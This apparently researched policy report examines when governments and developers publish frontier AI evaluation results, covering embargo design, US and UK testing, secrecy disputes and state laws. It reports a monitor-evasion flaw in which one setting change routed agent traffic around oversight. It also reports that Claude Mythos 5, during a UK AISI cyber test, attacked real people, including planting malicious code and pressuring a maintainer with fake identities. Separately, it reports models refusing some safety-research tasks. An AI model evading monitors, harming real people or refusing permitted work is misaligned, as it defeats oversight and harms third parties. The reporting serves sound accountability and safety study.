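# Delayed public disclosure of government-mandated AI evaluation results

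## What a disclosure delay is and why one might be used for AI evaluations

A disclosure delay, or embargo, is a set period during which the holder of a finished result keeps it from the public before releasing it. Academic journals, drug regulators, bank supervisors, patent offices and people who find software flaws all use such delays, which last from weeks to years. Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. They test the most capable AI models, or require someone else to, and after each test somebody has to decide whether to publish the result, how soon, and in how much detail.

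Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Laws identify them by the computing power used in training, or by the developer's spending or revenue. A mandated evaluation is a test of a frontier model that a law or binding order requires. Much testing is voluntary, including the pre-release testing that the US government asked developers to allow in June 2026 (R&D World, 2026). The distinction matters for disclosure because a developer that can refuse a test can also bargain over which results are made public.

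### What an evaluation produces and who holds it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. In the simplest form, the evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, and a program, often another language model, grades the answers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, covers this form and lists others that need separate treatment. These include red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than with, say, an internet search.

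An evaluation report contains a headline finding, such as a judgment about whether the model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the details beneath it: the scores, the methods, the test items and any weaknesses the testers discovered. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a good report on chemical and biological tests should contain: the threat the test bears on, the result that would rule danger in or out, the number of items and one example, the scoring method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the scores with their uncertainty, and a human baseline. The methods matter because a model given a clumsy prompt can fail at something it is able to do, so a low score means little until the reader knows how hard the evaluator tried to get the model to succeed.

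Information about weaknesses is the most sensitive part of an evaluation's results. In March 2026, a researcher from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks at the AI company Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes one of the flaws found, in which changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic and routed it around the monitoring entirely. Engineers need to know about such a flaw to fix it, but the same information would help anyone who wanted to exploit it.

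An evaluator can publish some information about an evaluation and withhold the rest. The *AITE Test Results* page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the model, the date, the test set and the score with its margin of error, but not the test items.

Who holds an evaluation result depends on who ran the test. Developers run many evaluations themselves, and they alone hold the results until they choose to share them. When an outside evaluator runs the test, both the evaluator and the developer hold the results, and the developer normally sees them before the public does. Government testers, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), add a third holder. Results can also be shared fairly widely inside a company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)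 records that Anthropic's policy promises results to government entities, staff, the board and an oversight trust, while the public gets summaries.

A delay usually withholds the only figure the public would have had, because outsiders can rarely find the result elsewhere. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that, for 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test), only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. So when the only public score is the developer's own, a delay withholds a check that might well have produced a different one.

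### The parts of a release rule

The full rule for disclosure, called a release rule, has six parts. One of them, the length of the wait, gets most of the attention.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the clock | The test ends, or the developer launches the model |
| Length | How long the clock runs | 30 days, or until a fix exists |
| Content | Which layers of the report come out | Headline finding and scores, without test items |
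| Audience | Who sees what, and when | Vetted researchers now, everyone later |
| Power to extend | Who may lengthen the wait, and on what grounds | The agency, once, for an unrepaired weakness |
| Default | What happens if time runs out and nobody acts | Publication, or continued secrecy |

If the delay starts at launch, when the public first gets to use the model, the results for a model that is never launched stay private indefinitely, even though it may be the company's most capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, relayed an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Starting the delay when the test ends avoids this problem, but it gives a developer who dreads the result a reason to argue that the test has not ended.

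What a report discloses usually depends on who receives it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides report contents into material for the public, material for trusted networks such as agencies and vetted researchers, and material for the few parties who must act on it. The Forum's members are AI developers, so its view of what should stay private is not neutral, but in most cases even its public tier includes high-level findings, the models tested and the study's limitations. Redaction, the removal of specified passages before publication, is the usual way to keep the tiers separate. For material that has to wait, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that researchers announce at once that the work exists and why they are holding it back. Outsiders then know to ask for it when the release date arrives.

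Who can extend a delay and what happens by default when it ends determine who has to make a case. If results are published by default, a party that wants secrecy must give a reason. Otherwise, outsiders must first learn that a result exists and then fight for its release. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause" that would let a developer block publication of findings, leaving only the purpose and dates of the assessment on record. They accept that such a clause might attract more developers. It would also make publication after any stated delay optional for the developer.

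Varying these parts gives four basic policies. Under immediate release, or a zero embargo, the result must be public at the moment of first publication or release. Under a fixed delay, the release date is set in advance and does not change. This makes it predictable and hard to manipulate, but the result may stay secret after the reason for secrecy has passed, or come out while that reason still holds. Release on an event, such as a repair or a product launch, follows the reason for secrecy more closely, but whoever controls the event controls the date. Permanent confidentiality means the public never gets the result and may never learn that the test took place.

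Delays often combine an event with a time limit. The Frontier Model Forum suggests withholding the details of a specific way to exploit a specific model until the developer has patched the flaw or a preset time, such as 12 months, has passed. The time limit is for cases where the developer never patches the flaw.

### Reasons to wait and the price of waiting

The simplest reason to delay disclosure is to give the developer time to fix a weakness. A published weakness helps attackers until the developer fixes it, and after that it mostly helps other developers who may have the same problem. If no fix is possible, or nobody is working on one, the delay only postpones the harm.

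Protecting commercially valuable information is a more awkward reason for delay. Evaluators with deep access see training environments, internal tools and unreleased models, and a rival would gain from reading about them. Developers also fear the embarrassment of a bad result, but that fear does not justify delay in the same way. An accurate finding that a model is unsafe hurts its developer because customers and officials respond to it, and allowing them to respond is much of the point of testing. Charnock and colleagues also argue that developers should be able to redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable.

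Another reason for a delay is to encourage developers to be candid with evaluators. Once a company gives an evaluator board minutes or incident reports, a court may be able to compel their disclosure, and Charnock and colleagues expect this to make developers reluctant to share them. Staff may also say less, or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluator cannot see. A promise of delay could reduce some of this caution, but only if it covers the raw material as well as the final report. The argument is strongest for voluntary testing, because a developer under a mandate can still be slow and guarded but cannot refuse to take part.

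The argument against a delay is that people keep making decisions while the result is withheld. Buyers, including the US government, choose models, and NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the federal procurement agency to support evaluation at the purchasing stage. Legislators write rules, and McCaslin and colleagues argue that published evaluations give governments the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. Researchers lose the chance to find errors in the test, and rival developers may repeat a mistake that has already been found. A delay does the most harm with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nobody can recall those files, so a warning after release comes too late to inform the main decision, which is whether to release the model.

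A delay may also leave staff at the developer, the evaluator and the agency holding what securities law calls material non-public information, meaning undisclosed facts that would matter to an investor and on which the law restricts trading. This is becoming a practical matter for AI companies. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both aiming to sell shares to the public within the following year.

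### A simple model of the timing

The benefits and harms of publicity both tend to fade, and a small model shows how this affects the best length for a delay. The model is only an illustration, and its inputs are round numbers chosen for convenience, not based on data.

Suppose that on each day *t* after a test ends, having the result in public does an amount of good b(t) and an amount of harm c(t), and that both decay exponentially:

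b(t) = b0 · e^(−t/Tb)

c(t) = c0 · e^(−t/Tc)

Here b0 and c0 are the daily amounts at the start, and Tb and Tc are lifetimes in days. After one lifetime, the daily amount has fallen to about 37% of where it began. Keeping the result secret for *d* days gives up the good of those days and avoids their harm. Another day of secrecy is therefore worth having as long as that day's harm exceeds that day's good, and the best delay ends where the two curves cross:

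d* = ln(c0/b0) / (1/Tc − 1/Tb)

The formula applies when the harm starts out larger than the benefit and fades faster. If the harm starts out smaller and fades faster, the holder should publish at once.

For example, publishing a report that contains a weakness the developer can fix within weeks might at first do four times as much harm as good (c0/b0 = 4), with a harm lifetime of 30 days and a benefit lifetime of 180 days. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386 and 1/30 − 1/180 = 1/36, so d* is about 50 days. A delay of *d* days loses a share 1 − e^(−d/Tb) of the total benefit. The last column below gives the total good minus the total harm, in units of the first day's benefit.

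| Delay | Benefit forfeited | Harm avoided | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| 50 days | 24% | 81% | 114 |
| 90 days | 39% | 95% | 103 |
| 180 days | 63% | over 99% | 66 |
| 365 days | 87% | over 99% | 24 |

Waiting 50 days nearly doubles the value of the result, and waiting a few weeks longer reduces that value only slightly. But the one-year delay is worse than no delay, even though publication on the first day would have done four times as much harm as good. The break-even point is about 197 days, long after almost all the harm has gone.

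A finite delay doesn't help if the harm from publishing a result outlasts the benefit. If the harm also starts out larger, it exceeds the benefit every day, so there is no good date to publish. If the harm starts out smaller, the choice is between publishing at once and never publishing, because waiting only loses the early days, when the benefit is larger than the harm. When publishing at once would do more harm than good overall, the holder has to redact the harmful part or withhold the whole result.

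Test items are the clearest example. If a developer trains on published questions, even by accident, its score overstates what its model can do, and the test is permanently compromised. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk, and NIST (2026) keeps the data for its new testing program sequestered. Detailed accounts of how someone might cause mass casualties also need lasting protection, and the Frontier Model Forum would keep the most serious of these mostly private even among trusted experts. Publishing a headline finding usually does little harm, so there is less reason to delay it. A single delay for a whole report will therefore be too long for some of its contents and too short for others.

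The curves are smooth, but harm from a software weakness may drop to almost nothing on the day of the patch. This favors tying release to an event, such as the patch, rather than to a fixed date. The lifetimes can also depend on the deadline. A developer that knows the publication date may repair the flaw sooner, which would shorten Tc.

### How quickly models turn over

How long the benefit lasts depends a good deal on how long the tested model stays current. R&D World cited one tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, as of early June, down from about 170 days in 2023. At those rates, a one-year delay would span about seven releases in 2026, compared with about two in 2023.

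Newer counts suggest that the pace of flagship releases has risen again, at least nominally. By Sullivan's figures, Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half up to late September, while OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) counted 14 flagships from the two companies in 265 days, or one every 19 days. At Anthropic's later rate, a one-year delay would cover 14 releases by that company alone.

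Sullivan points out, however, that many of the new releases are cheaper or faster versions of an existing flagship, and that the interval between new flagships barely changed during the year. That interval is probably the better guide for an evaluation result, since findings about a flagship's abilities may partly carry over to its cheaper versions. The research group Epoch AI measured something similar, the time each model spends at the top of an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. The next 17 leaders, through June 2026, led for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so the true median may be somewhat longer. The seven-week figure is close to the 50 days in the worked example by coincidence.

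Usage data provide a more direct check on how long buyers care. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported data from the web-hosting company Vercel showing that AI models had a half-life of about six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. If the benefit of a published result fell at that rate, its lifetime in the model above would be about 61 days instead of 180. The best delay would then lengthen to 82 days, because there would be less early benefit to weigh against the early harm. Waiting 82 days would forfeit 74% of the benefit, and waiting a year would forfeit 99.8%. The net value of publishing on the best date would fall from 114 to about 8.

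With numbers like these, choosing the date well gains very little, while removing the harmful passages and publishing the rest immediately gains much more. Vercel's customers build software and can switch models easily, so six weeks is likely too short for a hospital or a ministry with slow procurement. It is certainly too short for a legislator, who may want to know what last year's models could do to judge where the next ones are heading.

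## Government testing of AI models today: what is published and what is not

The United States government tests frontier models, but no federal law or order sets a date for publishing the results, so officials miss no deadline by withholding them. Federal agencies have collected safety findings since early 2024, at first by requiring developers to share them and later by agreement, and have published very little about American models.

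### From required reports to voluntary agreements

The compulsory period lasted about a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some control over the domestic economy. According to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*, from January 2024 developers whose models posed national security risks had to send the Commerce Department "vital information", including safety test results, before releasing those models to the public. The department did not publish what it received, and a spokesperson would not tell Axios which companies had to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

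Government testing of AI models is currently voluntary. In August 2024 the body now called CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. It tests these companies' models before and after release, often using versions whose developers have reduced or removed the safeguards. In the May announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

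Very few of these evaluations have a public report. CAISI published one on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on September 30, 2025, another on DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026, and a third on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. The latest reports on American models date from late 2024, when CAISI, under its old name, and the British institute published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. There may be other reports, so this count is a minimum. But even if all four reports that predate the May announcement are among the 40 evaluations, about nine in ten had no public report. The DeepSeek tests may not be among the 40, because NIST's figure covers work under the agreements with developers, and every announced agreement is with an American company.

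When CAISI does publish, it can be quick. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, while the weights were still private and a warning could still have mattered. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work.

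The written findings name Kimi K3 and an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, but describe the leading American models only as a group. A company choosing between suppliers therefore learns that one Chinese product has weak safeguards, but nothing comparable about any particular American one. This may be because CAISI needs nobody's permission to test a public Chinese model, and a harsh report on one doesn't put a voluntary agreement at risk.

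The date of the Kimi K3 report is also surprising, because six weeks earlier, on June 9, the Wall Street Journal had reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to a summary of the story in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, and people expected CAISI to keep testing models for the government's own use. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that the White House had already removed CAISI's new head in April, after four days, and that in May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

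Later in June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and testing organizations, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

Either the halt had an exception for Chinese models or officials had relaxed it by July. If there was an exception, it was narrow. The Kimi K3 report covers only cyber capabilities, and Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had called for that work, with publication "as appropriate".

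### Executive Order 14409 and its confidential framework

On June 2, 2026, a week before the Journal's story, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order set up a second testing process, led by the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA and other agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which the NSA's director uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and may work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

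The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the government can have access more than a month before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order contains almost nothing about disclosure. Agencies share their benchmark assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the government's access is subject to nondisclosure requirements. The order limits how long officials may examine a model before its early release, but sets no deadline for disclosing their findings.

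Officials finished the detailed framework by the start of August and kept it confidential. Neither they nor the developers have to release a review's results, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows about the review of OpenAI's Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say that OpenAI had submitted it. He called the process "productive".

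The framework is formally voluntary. The order does not authorize any licensing, preclearance or permit requirement, and a developer can decline a review without breaking the law. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) acknowledges this but also points to the "significant institutional architecture" behind the framework, including a review window that the government manages.

Critics call the testing mandatory in effect. De Mooy (2026) argued in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a Tech Policy Press essay, that developers probably go along because resisting would be worse for them. In the two months after the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using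 its products. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. Export controls are a separate power, and their use against Anthropic shows that the government can stop a model, but not that it would punish a developer for declining a review. Outsiders can't check, because refusals, like reviews, can be kept private. Still, a company that has just seen a rival's models go offline for 19 days doesn't need an explicit threat to feel pressure to accept a review.

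If the critics are right, the government also has less reason to offer confidentiality in return for cooperation.

### The lawsuit over the framework

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to the group's account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In its complaint, the group called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

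The group wanted the unclassified material by September 30. A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, responded to such demands by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The science office's first release came quickly, in mid-September, but nearly everything in its 132 pages was blacked out. Marcus (2026) posted some of the pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* and could learn only that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the conversation.

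The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages). It had to provide an index describing them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes.

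| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged deliberation |
| Draft executive order, May 24, 2026, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Privileged deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, and confidential business information |

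The index is more revealing than the 132 pages. The framework that critics have argued over since the summer is seven pages long. On June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were already telling labs which partners could have early access. This supports De Mooy's complaint that the process began informally and without published criteria. Protect Democracy also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse, but the index lists no such record.

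As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records. A ruling for Protect Democracy wouldn't make any evaluation result public, because the group asked for the rules, the participants and the legal basis, and none of the withheld records is a test report.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI also depends on voluntary agreements for access to models, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Yet in summer 2026 it published a very unflattering result about an American model within a week.

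In a routine test, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, giving an AI agent a task such as finding a protected piece of data. To measure the most the models could do, testers left internet access on and ran them without the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that in 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

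In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. A maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. UK AISI found no resulting harm.

| Date in 2026 | Days since discovery | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 25 to 28 | | The agents take the unsanctioned actions |
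| July 28 | 0 | UK AISI notices odd network traffic and ends all the runs within an hour |
| August 4 | 7 | UK AISI publishes a summary and a technical incident report |
| October 23 | 87 | UK AISI publishes a study of why the model did it, and Anthropic publishes its own |

In its August disclosure, UK AISI named both models and their developers, counted the actions and described the most serious ones. It also acknowledged that faulty instructions had led the agent to treat some tasks as impossible within the rules when they were not, and that it had not built real-time monitoring for the runs. Anthropic said the same day that it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

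UK AISI gave no explicit reason for the seven-day delay, but it said its staff spent that time reviewing all the runs, telling GitHub what had happened, working with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind, and contacting the people affected. This resembles a delay for repairs, where the disclosure date depends on when the work is finished.

The longer interval, 80 days from August to October, was spent on new research, and no one has said that a finished result was embargoed then either. In August UK AISI could not say whether the agent had known it was acting in the real world. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation to find out. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said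 that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers edited its record of the task to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, it attacked just as often.

Anthropic confirmed in its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions. It had said in September that it would examine them. Publication on the same day gave readers Anthropic's account, but the company was not the first to report, because UK AISI's main findings had been public since August.

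If UK AISI had waited until it understood the model's behavior, other testers would have gone 87 days without a useful warning. The warning applied to them too, since Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during another evaluator's cybersecurity tests, in that case by mistake. The early report was incomplete, but UK AISI said clearly what it didn't yet know, and the October study supplied much of the missing information.

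This case deserves only limited weight, though. UK AISI was reporting an incident, and its August summary gave no scores for the seven models on the two networks and named only two of the models. UK AISI also could hardly have kept the incident secret, because the malicious code was on a public website, a maintainer had argued with the agent there, and GitHub had to know. An ordinary bad score, known only to the tester and the developer, is much easier to withhold.

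Some evidence suggests that UK AISI publishes those as well. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but reported that two named Anthropic models, one of them a pre-release version, frequently refused to take part in some of the work. Two publications don't establish how much UK AISI keeps private, but they show that a government tester can name American models, report bad behavior and still work with the developers, at least when the developer is Anthropic, which may tolerate more scrutiny than most.

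### The case for secrecy and the case against

A column in Semafor defends the American approach. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the review's real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what is being developed. Knowing in advance what a model can do in cyberattack and defense could be strategically valuable, and a government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway. The column concedes that secret drug approvals or secret car safety tests would be unacceptable, and that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence in AI reviews either.

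The Cato Institute, by contrast, holds that the point of evaluating a model is to give the public a second opinion on the developer's safety claims, and that a hidden evaluation can't do this. Outsiders don't know who the evaluators are or whether they are competent. They may suspect that a model was approved or blocked because of its developer's relationship with the White House. Cato concludes that a framework like this is worse than none.

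The text of the order is closer to Semafor's account of the review's purpose. It concerns cyber capabilities and critical infrastructure, and it doesn't commit the government to certifying to the public that a model is safe. Cato's conclusion goes too far, because a secret review could still do some good, for example if a bank or a rural hospital finds and fixes its weaknesses before attackers get the same model. But Cato's complaint about favoritism still holds, because officials are not only gathering intelligence but also helping to decide who gets valuable products first.

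Semafor's argument also has a gap, because a head start is temporary. Once a model is on sale, foreign governments can test it themselves. They would usually test it with its safeguards on, so American officials who have seen it without them may keep an advantage for longer. But CAISI and UK AISI published this kind of information in the Kimi K3 report, which gave the average performance of the leading American models with safeguards disabled. If that was safe to release in July, it is hard to see why a similar headline figure from an NSA review would have to stay secret forever.

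Attack and defense also call for different kinds of secrecy, though the column treats them together. If a review finds unknown flaws in widely used software, defenders want them repaired quickly and can accept disclosure afterward. An agency that hopes to use those flaws against an adversary wants them to stay secret and unrepaired. Only offensive use supports indefinite secrecy, and it leaves everyone who runs the software vulnerable.

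Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group that has urged the White House to release the framework, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Protecting cyber strategy doesn't justify withholding the framework's legal basis, and the government hasn't argued that it does. It claimed only privilege, not national security, for the draft order it cited as the record of its legal authority.

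De Mooy accepts that the detailed benchmark should stay classified but wants the government to publish the threshold that triggers a review. Export control officials have done this for decades, publishing the encryption strength or computing performance that brought a product under the rules while keeping their assessment methods classified.

De Mooy acknowledges that developers can design around a published threshold by staying below a limit on training computation, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the previous federal rule, and then making the model more capable with inexpensive additional training. She proposes using the public number as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities and a power to update the criteria. That seems workable, though it leaves some of the uncertainty she wants to remove, since a developer below the number could still face a review.

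The names of the trusted partners are sensitive too. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists, and an attacker might want to know which power company is testing a new model. But this doesn't explain why the standards for choosing partners are secret. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that NIST publish those standards. She also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. She would have federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities, check the assessments. These checks would catch some errors, but they would address concerns about favoritism less well than concerns about competence because nothing would be made public.

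De Mooy also asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, with prompt public notice of any restriction. She notes that one bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would introduce transparency mandates, independent audits and security testing. Her request is modest, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from a count of reviews. Competitors might learn something, because so few companies make frontier models that readers could often guess which one had received a bad result. A restriction on a model already on the market would be hard to hide anyway. When the government shut down Anthropic's models in the summer, every customer found out at once, but they didn't know what officials had found or what it would take to get the models back.

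## Frontier AI laws and bills: what must be made public, and when

Federal testing in the United States is voluntary, so the legal duties to publish information about a frontier model's risks come from laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. Members of Congress have also proposed federal duties. Usually, the developer publishes a summary quickly, while the full evaluation or audit report stays confidential indefinitely. None of the four laws sets a deadline for publishing the full report.

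### Late model cards

Before these laws took effect, developers decided for themselves when to publish safety results, and some published them only after people were using the model. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to users on March 25, 2025. It published the model card, which describes the model and Google's tests of it, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying the March release was experimental. The company had signed voluntary commitments at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including one to be publicly transparent about how it managed severe risks, but they set no deadline for publishing test results.

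Three weeks is a short embargo in most fields, but it matters more when products change this fast. If a result loses value as quickly as usage falls in Vercel's data, with a half-life of about six weeks, a three-week wait loses about 29% of that value. Model cards rarely contain much that would help an attacker, so the delay prevents little harm to offset the loss.

California responded to the general problem by requiring developers to publish a summary at launch. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the successor bill, SB 53, as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. The timing rule covers delays like Google's, though it would be hard to show that Google's delay in particular led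 to it.

SB 53 may not cover every release, because it doesn't count a model as deployed if the developer shares it mainly for development or evaluation. A developer that labels a release "experimental" could argue that its users are evaluators. That argument would have been weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ordinary subscribers could use, but it would be stronger for a preview open to a few hundred companies. The main federal bill has the same exception.

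### Summaries at launch in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize in the report their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model card containing this information meets the requirement.

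California requires only a summary to be published without an embargo, and the law doesn't specify how detailed it must be. The law doesn't require the details that McCaslin and colleagues want in a report on biological tests, such as a human baseline. A developer could probably comply with a few paragraphs.

The full assessments stay with the company. SB 53 requires no outside audit, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will therefore depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is broadly how an outsider would discover that a summary was misleading. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban can be enforced only after someone notices one.

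The law has different rules for models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. By default, they must do so every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and there is no later date for their release. If AI companies start keeping their best models for themselves, as staff at two of them have reportedly discussed, Californians would not learn from this law how dangerous those models are.

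From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. The report does not cover risk assessments. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators say that incident reporting lets the government monitor and respond to events. Confidential reports can serve that purpose, but they don't help a hospital choose a model. With so few frontier developers, an anonymous total may not tell outsiders much about which one has a problem.

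New York's RAISE Act requires public reports with much the same material as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, notes that developers have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Unlike California's law, the act creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. If that power extends to the contents of transparency reports, New York could require more detail without passing another law.

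Developers in New York and California make their own redactions. In New York they may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They must describe what they removed and why, where possible, and keep the unredacted information for five years. California's terms are nearly identical. Neither law requires developers to get approval before redacting, or to restore a passage once the reason for removing it no longer applies.

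### Illinois and the 30-day clock

Illinois's SB 315 requires transparency reports at deployment, as California does. From January 1, 2028, it also requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither California nor New York has this requirement. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other.

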